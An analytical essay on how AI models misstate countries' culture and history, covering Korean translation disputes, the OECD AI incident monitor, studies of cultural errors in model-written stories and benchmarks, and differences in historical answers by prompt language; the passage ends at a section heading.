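# When AI models get a country's culture or history wrong: whether it is a harm, and who decides what is accurate

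## What counts as a mistake about a country, and what counts as a harm?

General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, translate text and make pictures, sometimes misstate a country's customs, history or place names. Some governments, campaigners and researchers treat this as an injury to a people or its culture. Others see it as ordinary error, or as a difference of perspective that fact-checking could not remove.

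A complaint in South Korea in April 2026 illustrates most of the disagreement. Seo Kyung-duk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University who campaigns over how foreign companies present Korea, wrote on Facebook that Google Translate was getting two Korean words wrong. According to Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?*, the service turned "Dokdo", the Korean name for a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, into "Takeshima", the Japanese name. It also turned "kimchi" into the Chinese word *paocai*, which Seo described as a completely different food. There was precedent for translating both words differently. A Netflix show had spelled out "Dokdo" by its Korean sound in Japanese subtitles the year before, and in 2021 the South Korean government had revised its translation guidelines to make *xinqi* the proper Chinese for kimchi. Asia Business Daily's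 *Google Removes 'Chinese' from English Translation of 'Cabbage for Kimchi'* records another complaint, in which Seo asked Google to replace *paocai* with *xinqi*.

### How the complaint became an "AI incident"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm from AI. Its entry on the case, *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy*, classifies the two translations as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that they misinformed people and portrayed Korean culture wrongly, and that this can count as "harm to communities and cultural rights". The entry cites no law and identifies nobody whose rights suffered. It is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

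The definition behind the label comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. On their definition an AI incident has taken place when an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
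- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to the environment or to communities.

If such harm could plausibly follow but has not yet done so, the event is an "AI hazard" instead.

In the notes to this list, Perset and Aranda define a community as any set of people who live in the same place or share a characteristic or activity, so Koreans qualify. Misinformation falls under (c), but only in relation to a breach of fundamental rights, so a false statement is not a harm merely because it is false. Damage to a person's reputation also falls under (c), and damage to an organisation's reputation falls under (d), as a kind of harm to property. The notes do not cover a country's reputation or explain what counts as harm to a community, although an annex counts damage to a community's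 social fabric as harm to the public interest.

The paper opens with a notice that it does not prejudge the status of any territory or the name of any territory, city or area. The monitor's entry on Google Translate lacks this caution. It treats the appearance of "Takeshima" in a Japanese translation as an error, even though it describes Takeshima as the Japanese name for a disputed territory.

How that could happen becomes clearer from the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The process runs daily, and language models do the sorting:

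1. A news platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups reports of the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem to have nothing to do with AI harm, working from a summary of each. A larger one, GPT-4o, then classifies the remainder as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
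3. The same two models classify the individual articles, and the event takes whichever label is commonest among them.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. Software compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, and o3-mini judges whether to merge them.

The OECD's page gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards remain each day, about 10 and about 30. None of the steps involves checking whether the news is right, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify third-party information. So if the coverage consists of Korean newspapers reporting a Korean professor's complaint about errors, the entry will describe errors. The entry is decent evidence that people complained and that the press took the complaint seriously, but weak evidence that anyone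 was harmed.

### Where the answers come from

The most likely explanation for both translations is the way such systems learn. A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. During training, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage, compares those probabilities with the word that does come next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that this word would have scored a little higher. After enough passages, the probabilities roughly match how often writers use each wording. Translation systems learn in a similar way from sentences paired across two languages. Japanese writers nearly always call the islets Takeshima, and Chinese writers commonly use *paocai* for kimchi, so the system is likely to produce those words.

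This process can make a model leave out less common versions of a story. If, for example, seven in ten texts give one version and three give another, a model that always gives its most probable answer will give the first version every time. Developers also use people's ratings of sample answers to train the model to favor some kinds of reply. This further training may correct the imbalance or introduce a new one.

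There is some direct evidence that AI translation shifts a text toward the reader's conventions. *AI Translation and the Handling of Cultural Vocabulary* (Kim, 2026) compares Japanese translations of a Korean work of political philosophy by ChatGPT and similar models with versions that 18 advanced learners of Korean had edited. It focuses on a handful of politically loaded terms, including the Korean phrase for Japan's forced occupation. The models wrote fluent Japanese, but they tended to simplify or neutralise those terms to suit what Japanese society takes for granted. The study covers only one book and one pair of languages, so it shows that this happens but is little evidence of how often.

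An AI system can also take its answer from a document it looks up when someone asks. In October 2025, the AI search service of Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, told people who searched for "Japanese territory" that it consisted of Dokdo, the Northern Territories and the Senkaku Islands. *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (Financial News, 2025) reported that the source was Japan's foreign ministry. The ministry does claim all three, but the answer presented its claim as fact by leaving out the attribution. A Korean company's product made this mistake about Korean territory, which suggests that such mistakes are not limited to foreign developers.

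### Four kinds of statement

Whether an output is mistaken depends first on what kind of statement it is. A *settled fact* is a statement that the available record supports and that no serious body of scholarship disputes. The US State Department got several settled facts wrong on 26 July 2026, when it showed a map of Africa at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro. The map named Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon. *State Department says it made an unfortunate error when it mislabeled countries* (Hansler, 2026), a CNN report, found that all six were in the wrong place. Nigeria, which has a long coast, appeared landlocked in the Sahara. Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa, and Côte d'Ivoire was on the wrong side of the continent. A Reuters analysis, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), found a watermark in the image that signals OpenAI tools. Nobody defended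 the map, because where these countries lie does not depend on national perspective and can be checked in any atlas.

A *claim about practice* is a statement about what people in a country do or value, which may be true of some of them and false of others. "Koreans eat kimchi at every meal" is one. "The Chinese for kimchi is *paocai*" is another, because it is about how Chinese speakers talk. Checking such a claim means finding out how many people it is true of and which ones, so a flat yes or no will usually mislead. Seo's argument about kimchi combines two points that need different evidence. Korean kimchi and Sichuan-style *paocai* are different dishes, which is a fact about food, but this doesn't show that a translator who writes *paocai* has misreported Chinese usage. South Korea's 2021 guideline prescribes a word that people may or may not adopt.

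A *contested account* is a version of past events that has documented rivals, and models usually get one wrong by leaving the rivals out. South Korea holds that the treaty by which Japan annexed Korea in 1910 was void from the start, while Japan's position has been that it was valid at the time. If a model gives one position as plain history, its reader won't learn that the other exists, even if every detail about dates and signatures is correct. An account can be contested even when one version is better supported than another, so a model can also mislead by presenting a weak version and a strong one as equals.

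A *disputed name* is a place name whose use people widely take to support one side of a dispute. "Dokdo" and "Takeshima" refer to the same islets, and neither name is true or false in the way a statement is. But facts about a place can be settled even when its name is disputed. An article about Japanese navy curry in the British newspaper The Guardian implied that Japan governs the islets. After a Korean resident protested, the paper changed the wording to say that Korea governs them, as Asia Business Daily's *"Dokdo Governed by Japan"?* reported. The article was wrong about who administers the islets, which can be checked, whereas the question of who ought to own them depends on rival accounts of history and law. Calling "Takeshima" a mistranslation assumes an answer to a separate question, which is what a translation program should call the islets when writing for Japanese readers.

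Some requests have no correct answer. In *광복절 대표 얼굴은?* ("Who should be the face of Liberation Day?", 2026), Choi Hyo-kyung, a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, asked the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini which single independence activist they would put on a poster for the 15 August 2026 anniversary of Korea's liberation from Japanese rule. ChatGPT's answer was Yu Gwan-sun, a young protester, on the grounds of courage and sacrifice. Gemini's was Kim Ku, described as head of Korea's provisional government and the movement's spiritual pillar. ChatGPT's poster showed Yu facing the viewer against a colourless background, and Gemini's showed Kim in bright tones, hands together, looking into the distance. Both included the national flag, which Choi had not requested.

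Neither choice is an error, because preferring a martyr to a statesman is a judgement about what the day means. A false statement about either person's life would be an error. An AI industry source told Choi that differences in what models have learned show more clearly on questions like this, with no fixed answer. That is plausible, although the article describes only one exchange with each chatbot, and the same question on another day might have produced another hero. The choice of hero matters because so many people use these chatbots. According to the article, 23.67 million people in South Korea used the ChatGPT app in July, and 9.47 million used Gemini. If a chatbot with that many users reliably picked the same few heroes, it could change whom people remember even if it never made a factual error.

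### Error, bias, offence and harm

A *bias* is a lean in one direction across many outputs, which may appear even if each output is acceptable by itself. An *error* is a single output that conflicts with a settled fact or misreports what people do. *Offence* is a reaction, which a true statement can provoke and a false one may not. *Harm* means that somebody ends up worse off in a way that matters. Any of these can easily occur without the others, but people arguing about AI and national culture often switch between them without noticing.

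The African map, for example, was clearly wrong, and it caused offence. Semafor's *US State Dept mislabels every country on Africa map* reports that an AIDS expert called it "disrespectful". Bias is unproven, since one image cannot show whether the tool misplaces African countries more often than European ones. The two databases that recorded a harm do not agree on who was harmed. The OECD's *US State Department AI-Generated Map Error Causes Misinformation at AIDS Conference* (2026) lists misinformation and reputational harm, without saying whose reputation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1616* (2026) lists the allegedly harmed parties as the conference's attendees, the department's African partners, public trust, "epistemic integrity" and the State Department itself. Calling the department a victim of its own slide seems odd, though its reputation probably did suffer most. Much of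 what people found disrespectful was also human conduct. The department blamed a team member who had hastily altered the slides just before the event, and a former official quoted by Hansler blamed cuts that had left junior staff without enough supervision.

Researchers have a narrower term, *representational harm*, for the injury that campaigners such as Seo have in mind. It is harm that comes from how an output portrays a group, or from leaving the group out, rather than from denying it goods or opportunities. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) complain that writers on AI use "harm" both for what a system does and for what happens in the world as a result. Corvi and colleagues use it only for the result. A system may stereotype a group (treat its members as alike, different from outsiders, and genuine members only if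 they have the trait in question), demean it, or engage in erasure, which makes a set of groups look simpler or more alike than it is. The harm occurs when the output entrenches a social hierarchy that unfairly gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others.

Accuracy hardly matters in this account. A stereotype can be flattering, a statement that is true of most people in a country can still make outsiders of the rest, and an error can leave every hierarchy unchanged. Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment occurs when the system produces the output, and they treat changes in people's beliefs or feelings as additional effects, which may come then or later. Investigators can inspect outputs and survey beliefs, but a slight strengthening of a hierarchy is much harder to observe. This is the account's weak point, because it makes claims of entrenchment difficult to refute.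 Such claims also fit poorly with the OECD's scheme, which reserves "incident" for harm that has already happened.

*Erasure* matters most for disputes about countries, where it usually means presenting one group's account as the only one. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone who claims erasure has to specify: what was erased, and in which output; what information the output should reflect; which unjust social or historical patterns it risks repeating; what better output was available; and how the actual output gives less weight to what was erased than the better one would. The paper does not try to judge which outputs are cases of erasure.

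Seo's complaint about the islets can meet every condition on the list. The Korean name is the target, the Japanese translation is the output, and the better alternative is "Dokdo" in Japanese letters, as in the Netflix subtitles. The information requirement is also met, because the user typed the Korean name. If the user had typed only "the islets", it would be unfair to blame the translation for leaving the name out. The difficult condition is the unjust pattern. Someone who sees "Takeshima" as a continuation of Japan's colonial rule over Korea will find erasure, while someone who sees it as the ordinary Japanese word for the place, as "Germany" is the English word for Deutschland, will not. The definition identifies this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

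Liu and colleagues also argue that developers can't excuse an omission just by saying that the missing material was never in the training data. What a system should reflect depends partly on what its developers offer it as, so people who ask a general-purpose system about non-Western traditions may reasonably expect it to reflect what is written in other languages, even if it learned only from English.

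### Mistakes and fakes

Fakes differ from all these cases, in which the system produced something its user had not set out to get. In May 1980, soldiers killed large numbers of civilians while putting down an uprising in the South Korean city of Gwangju. A long-discredited story blames the uprising on North Korea. Asia Business Daily's *AI-Generated 'May 18 Fake Newspaper' Spreads Online* described apparently AI-made images of a newspaper page, dated 20 May 1980, that revived the story. Police arrested a woman in her fifties whom they accuse of posting the fake page, on charges that include defamation and breach of a special law on the uprising, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake News Claiming May 18 Was a 'Spy Operation' Spread Online*.

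The OECD's monitor lists *AI-Generated Fake News Distorts South Korea's 5·18 Democratic Movement* as an "AI Incident" with harm to communities, the same label it gives the translation of "kimchi". The case for harm is much stronger here, since survivors and bereaved families are identifiable people with something to lose. But the incident is much weaker evidence that the model knew too little about Korea. Whoever made the fake newspaper page wanted a falsehood, and teaching the model more Korean history would not have prevented it. The page bore the masthead of the Gwangju Ilbo, which did not exist under that name in 1980, and a better-informed model might have made the forgery more convincing by picking a paper that did.

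## How often do models misdescribe everyday culture, and why?

Complaints like Seo's depend on someone noticing a mistake and objecting, so they can't show how often models get a culture wrong. Estimating that requires a large batch of outputs and readers who know the place. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used both to study stories set in India, and reported that 88% of the stories misrepresented Indian culture in some way. That percentage covers much more than factual mistakes. The study also found that the models often had the correct information about facts their stories got wrong.

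### Stories set in India

The researchers began by asking Indian readers what counts as a misrepresentation. Nine people from an Indian academic institution met in three focus groups, and another fifteen answered surveys individually. They read English stories by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the places they came from, marked whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories. When they later wrote guidelines for a larger group of readers, they warned that three of these were "not necessarily errors".

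| Category | Something readers objected to | An error, according to the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | *Khakhra*, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, served as a freshly cooked breakfast | Yes |
| Factual error | A market in the city of Guntur that does not exist | Yes |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | *Phuphaji*, the husband of one's father's sister, used as a word for an aunt | Yes |
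| Logical error | A temple priest called Father Thomas | Yes |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune decorated for a single wedding | Not necessarily |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household | Not necessarily |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" in place of the name of a dish | Not necessarily |

For the main study, 108 paid annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories of about 1,000 words, set in a place they knew well. Six models wrote the 540 stories, some in English and some in 13 Indian languages. Two of the models were commercial (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four were open, meaning anyone can download them (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Aya). The annotators highlighted 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, or roughly one in every five sentences.

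The count depended heavily on the language. Annotators marked 56% more misrepresentations in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil stories than in English ones, and about four times as many in nine languages with less available text, such as Telugu, Odia and Sindhi. Linguistic mistakes grew the most. Cultural inaccuracies fell, from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 and 0.4 in the two groups of Indian languages, probably because these stories mentioned fewer dishes, garments, rituals and other local details that a model could get wrong.

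Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of over a million. The difference was largest for cultural and factual errors. The statistical effect was small, and the pattern did not hold for the Aya model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on most measures. Its stories contained the most cultural detail, averaging 87 local items each, and annotators objected to only 4.5% of those items. Llama 3.3 had slightly fewer misrepresentations per story than Gemini (3.5 against 3.9), but its stories averaged only 46 local items. On a scale of one to five, readers rated Gemini's stories 4.1 for relatability and Llama's 3.3.

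### What the 88% measures

The 88% is the share of stories in which an annotator marked at least one passage. Each story seems to have had only one reader, since 108 annotators read five stories each. Annotators were asked to mark phrases that were wrong or that felt awkward, out of place or clichéd. A story therefore counted toward the 88% whether the marked passage was a spelling mistake, a plot hole or a cultural detail such as a cup of filter coffee.

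The 88% figure is therefore not the share of stories that contained something false about India. It also doesn't show how serious the problems were, or whether a second reader from the same town would have agreed. One focus-group participant marked a camel ride into the desert beyond Jodhpur as a factual error, saying there is no desert at the city's edge, yet Jodhpur is widely described as a gateway to the Thar Desert. Whether local readers should have the last word is a separate question. The requests also made problems more likely, because many asked for a wedding, a festival or a tourist learning unfamiliar traditions but gave the model only a place name.

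The share of local details that annotators rejected is a better guide to accuracy. It ranged from 4.5% for Gemini to 11.4% for Aya. Those rates are low, but a 1,000-word story has dozens of local details, and a few wrong ones are enough to make it read as if an outsider wrote it.

The study also did not compare the models' stories with stories by Indian writers, or with models' stories about a country that models tend to describe more accurately. *JuICE* (2026), by researchers at Google and in South Korea and Indonesia, partly provides the second comparison. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two other models searched them for cultural and linguistic errors, and an error counted only if all the native speakers who checked it agreed.

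Under this stricter rule, Americans still found 4.4 errors per answer about the United States. Answers in English about the other three countries had between 5.4 and 6.7 errors, about a quarter to a half more, which is a much smaller gap than a reader would expect from the 88% figure alone. Answers in Bengali about Bangladesh had 11.6.

About half of the errors in the American answers were matters of tone, connotation or missing context that no fact-checker could settle. Similarly, a story set in Indonesia used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. When the researchers tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 as judges, the six best found only 19% to 31% of the cases in which an answer had left out essential cultural context. Studies that use models as judges will therefore probably undercount these errors.

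### Knowing a fact and using it

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant facts by turning the annotators' objections into 1,683 standalone questions, which a language model drafted and 61 people checked. On average, the six models answered 76.9% of the questions correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions that came from their own stories, where the averages work out to 76% and 60%. So a model would often write something false about a ritual or a monument, then give the right answer when asked about it directly.

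The *khakhra* breakfast shows how this could happen. The story had the right region and a real Gujarati food, but it presented *khakhra* as fresh from the kitchen, when people typically eat it ready-made. Asking a model whether *khakhra* is usually a ready-to-eat snack would direct it to that detail, while asking it for a story would not. "Gujarat" makes *khakhra* a likely word, and a morning scene makes the smell of fresh cooking likely. A system that produces likely continuations may put the two together even if the combination was never common in its training data. This is a guess, since the researchers did not look inside the models. They also never asked GPT-4 about *khakhra*, because the example came from the focus groups and the questions came from the later stories.

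In one story set in the state of Manipur, a grandfather talked about the Polo Ground "where Paona Brajabashi's statue stood". The annotator objected that the statue of this local hero is at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the objection became a question about where in Manipur the statue stands. That question tests knowledge of a settled fact, but others do not. In one, the model had to pick which of two sentences about *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, was a cliché. It could do so by recognising the style of a cliché.

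The scores need some discounting for this reason. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a study of knowledge about the Igbo people of Nigeria, concluded that models can do well on multiple-choice tests by matching patterns, without understanding the culture. In the Indian question bank, 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false. Even if the models got all of those right, they must have answered about 59% of the remaining English questions correctly to reach their average, which guessing can't explain.

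The gap between 76.9% in English and 59.8% in Indian languages is harder to interpret. The questions in Indian languages came from different stories and were not translations of the English ones, and only 28% of them were multiple choice, so part of the gap may come from harder questions. Still, about four in ten answers in Indian languages were wrong, and many of those errors could come from missing knowledge. Failure to apply knowledge seems to explain most of the errors in English and a smaller share in Indian languages.

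### Tests across many countries

Models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the Indian stories. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, several of them from 2026, on 1,064 questions about history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products. Native speakers wrote the questions in 11 languages from local sources, and the test treats one answer to each as correct. The overall score combines the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share of its definite answers that were correct.

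Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8%. The weakest model scored 26.2%. The researchers wanted hard questions, so they tried each one on three models, five times per model, and sent the ones that proved easy back for review. The scores therefore don't show how often models get an ordinary question about Thailand or Mexico wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, including its own, which could have biased the results in its favour.

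Models didn't always score highest in English. Gemini scored 74.9% on the English questions and 73.9% on the Korean ones, but did better in French and Russian. Its lowest scores were in Japanese (52.8%) and Chinese (56.8%), although the Japanese set had more of the hard material. Other models' scores varied far more by language. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 55.7% in Chinese and 34.0% in Korean.

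Users get little warning when an answer is wrong. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time on questions where they reported more than 90% confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 was a partial exception, as it declined to commit to an answer on 39% of the questions and gave the fewest wrong answers of any model, at 22%. Asking again doesn't show which answer is correct, since the same model could get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

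Models can do much worse on communities with very little presence online. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 6,191 riddles that members of 62 communities in 45 countries wrote in their own languages. Solvers must apply facts as well as know them. To solve "Name of the German 9/11", for example, a model must read the date in the German order, as 9 November, and recall that Germans call that day *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. The best model solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those from either Lumasaba speakers in Uganda or Mongondow speakers in Indonesia. Each community typically had only one or two writers, so a low score may partly reflect one person's taste in riddles, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

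### Which parts of a culture get mentioned

A description can be accurate and still dwell on things that people in the country don't much care about. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, tried to measure this for Italy, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and India. They used a survey that had asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important, and sorted the answers into 11 facets such as cuisine, fashion, sports and social customs. They then built a profile of each country from the share of mentions that went to each facet.

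Architecture and physical spaces came first in every country, with 45% of mentions on average, followed by social customs with 14%. The shares of other categories varied by country. Cuisine made up 14% of mentions in France but under 4% in South Korea, where communication, which includes language and gesture, made up 14%. Architecture's lead is partly due to how answers were sorted. For example, when an Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, the answer counted as a physical space, although the respondent may well have been thinking of religion.

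The researchers then gave three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 85 kinds of request about each country and sampled five responses to each. They built matching profiles from these 425 responses per country and model. GPT-4o's and Claude's profiles fitted people's answers less well the further a country was from the United States on a scale of cultural distance, while Gemini's showed no such trend. All three models' profiles were too evenly spread. Their errors were also nearly the same, with correlations of about 0.97 between models. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared bias in training, a "tourist gaze" that favours what outsiders find exotic.

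The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The count registered only whether a response mentioned a facet, however briefly, so a long answer that touches on all 11 gives each a share of about 9%. For architecture to reach 45%, every answer would have to mention it and the average answer could mention only about two facets, but hardly any long description of a country covers so few. The counting method alone could therefore produce much of the evenness, and the resulting shortfall on architecture would make any three models' errors look alike. People and models also answered different questions, since the survey asked what matters most and the requests to the models included things like travel advice. "Tourist gaze" is also an odd name for the failing, since locals mentioned buildings and places more than anything else. The trend with cultural distance is more interesting, though it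 is based on nine countries.

### Why the mistakes happen

Experiments show that models' poor understanding of some languages explains only part of the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, this closed about a fifth of the gap in performance between those communities and ones with plenty of text. Chen and colleagues found that translating their questions into English raised a score from 21.1% to 25.5%. In the Igbo study, most models' gaps in knowledge were already there in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made the writing worse.

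A shortage of training text about a culture is the cause with the most evidence, although that evidence is mostly correlational. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that where developers have released or described their training data, it is often at least 90% English. That data will contain little about a small town in Odisha, and even less written by people who live there. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), a review of such tests, cites a 16-country study in which models did better on cultures with a larger presence online. The extra errors about small Indian towns fit this pattern, as does a search in which Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for the answers to only 43 of their 913 non-English questions.

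The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models on quiz questions. All of them correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, which is the sort of fact encyclopedias record. Only four correctly answered what was on a pin that the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, an American bestseller, receives from a merchant. Models can get everyday and popular details wrong even for a culture that dominates the internet.

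Proving that sparse text causes the errors would require two models that differ only in the amount of local text in their training data. As a rough substitute, Chen and colleagues compare CroissantLLM, a small model built with French in mind, with a general model of the same size. CroissantLLM answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly (13.1%), and the general model answered 3 (3.6%). The two models also differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe the comparison as trend evidence.

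In the same study, web search raised scores by four or five percentage points for two models and did not improve a third's. It should have helped more if missing text were the only cause of the errors. Either the facts are hard to find online or the models fail to use what they find, which would be the same weakness that the Indian stories revealed.

Data filtering could make the shortage worse. Developers discard collected pages that look like spam or bad writing, often using software that scores each page for quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that developers' own values can affect how they define quality. A filter that prefers text resembling a reference book would throw out a lot of local forums, where people mention that nobody serves *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice,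 at a wedding. This effect on local forums is an inference, because the cited research is about values in filters and does not measure cultural mistakes.

Training on text translated from English may be another cause. A developer with too little Telugu text can translate English pages into Telugu, but the model will then learn to write fluent Telugu about everyday life elsewhere. Translation can also remove local meaning, as when loaded Korean terms became neutral in Kim's Japanese translations. The link between translated training text and cultural errors is again inferred. There is firmer evidence that translated tests hide the problem, because a translated American exam still covers American subjects. Chen and colleagues found that one version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 ranked second on both an English-centred test and a Chinese one, but eighth on their locally written questions.

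Finally, the later training that makes a model agreeable may narrow what it writes. If the people who rate sample answers prefer details they recognise, the model will learn to write that a South Indian morning smells of filter coffee. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and a model that favours likely words will produce the best-known details even without such training. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing models before and after this stage of training, which neither Bhagat and colleagues nor MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues did.

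Biderman and colleagues say such comparisons are too rare in general, because researchers study finished models and companies patch them. Their example is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model itself.

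## Does a model tell the same history in every language?

A model with less knowledge in Telugu than in English will make more mistakes in Telugu. The language of a question can also change which version of the past the model gives. This is a *prompt-language effect*, a change in an answer's content caused by the language of the question.

In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered questions about culture and history differently depending on the language. According to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese*, DeepSeek called kimchi a signature Korean food when the agency asked in Korean about its origin. In Chinese it answered that the origin was "not Korea, but China", and in English that kimchi was "related to Korea". It called the Dano festival a Korean tradition in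 Korean, but a Chinese holiday in Chinese and English. The agency also asked about the Northeast Project, a Chinese history programme that Koreans accuse of claiming ancient Korean kingdoms for China. DeepSeek mentioned "various perspectives" in Korean, but called the project legitimate in the other two languages. ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a model from Naver, gave the same answers in every language.

This evidence is weak because the agency was mainly warning about DeepSeek's handling of personal data, and the report quotes a few answers without giving the number of times the agency asked. The Chinese wording also matters because *paocai* can mean Sichuan pickles, which do come from China, as well as kimchi. DeepSeek explicitly denied a Korean origin, which suggests it was answering about kimchi, but it's hard to be sure without the exact question.

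DeepSeek gave English speakers the Chinese version of Dano, though they have no obvious stake in it, so its answers also don't fit the simple explanation that it flatters every audience.

### Who invented the radio?

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, tested for this effect on a much larger scale. They chose 21 inventions and discoveries, nearly all with documented rival claimants from different countries. One is radio, which Italians credit to Guglielmo Marconi and Russians credit to Alexander Popov, whom they honour every year on Radio Day.

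For each invention, the researchers wrote an open question ("Who invented X?") and others that named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?"). They put these into twelve languages and sent each of the 1,380 prompts five times to eleven models from China, the United States and Europe. They collected 75,896 usable answers in June 2026. Two language models recorded whom each answer named, and neither marked its own answers. Where both marked the same answers, they agreed 98.4% of the time. No human coders checked their decisions.

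Only 4.6% of the answers gave a single inventor as settled fact, which Guey and colleagues count as erasure. Another 34.9% named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or some doubt, and 60.5% presented the credit as disputed. The 4.6% probably understates how often erasure happens in ordinary use, because most of the questions named two candidates. When the question was open, 11.2% of answers gave one name. The rate also varied by invention: it was under 1% for radio and 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

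To measure the effect of language, the researchers gave each claimant an "associated language", the language of the country most closely identified with the claim. They then compared how often models named the claimant in that language and in the other eleven.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
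| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Nikola Tesla | Radio | English | 72% | 71% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Carl Wilhelm Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% |

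Across all 49 claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that the answer named them by about 80%, after adjustment for factors such as answer length. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean 80% more mentions. An 80% increase in odds raises a probability of 50% to 64%, but a probability of 98% only to 98.9%. The average gain in probability was about six percentage points. Popov is an extreme case, with odds about six times higher in Russian than in other languages.

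This arithmetic mostly explains why the rates for Marconi and dominant English-language figures such as Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers barely change. Models name them almost every time in every language, which leaves little room for an increase. But it can't explain Tesla, whose rate could have risen much further and barely did. Perhaps writers in other languages repeat English-language accounts so often that asking in English adds little. Popov, by contrast, seems to be credited with inventing radio mostly in Russian text.

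To find out what drives the effect, Guey and colleagues counted how many kinds of official honour each claimant receives at home, such as statues, stamps and holidays. The effect was stronger for people with more honours, but honours were neither necessary nor sufficient. Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable type, has none by this count and still gained 11 points in Korean, while Scheele has five and gained nothing in Swedish. The length of a person's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little. The most likely cause is some broader difference in what people write in each language, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. Models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the study can't separate the effect of reading a question in a language from the effect of answering in it.

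The researchers think a Russian user is not harmed just by hearing about Popov. They object that users aren't told the answer depends on the language, and that the pattern sharpens an existing inequality, because dominant figures appear in every language while others appear mainly in the language of their own country. "Sharpens" seems too strong, because if models named Popov in 48% of answers in every language, Russian speakers would hear of him less and English speakers would hear of him no more often than they do now. The better objection is that English speakers miss out on learning about figures like Popov.

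### The question's language or the developer's country?

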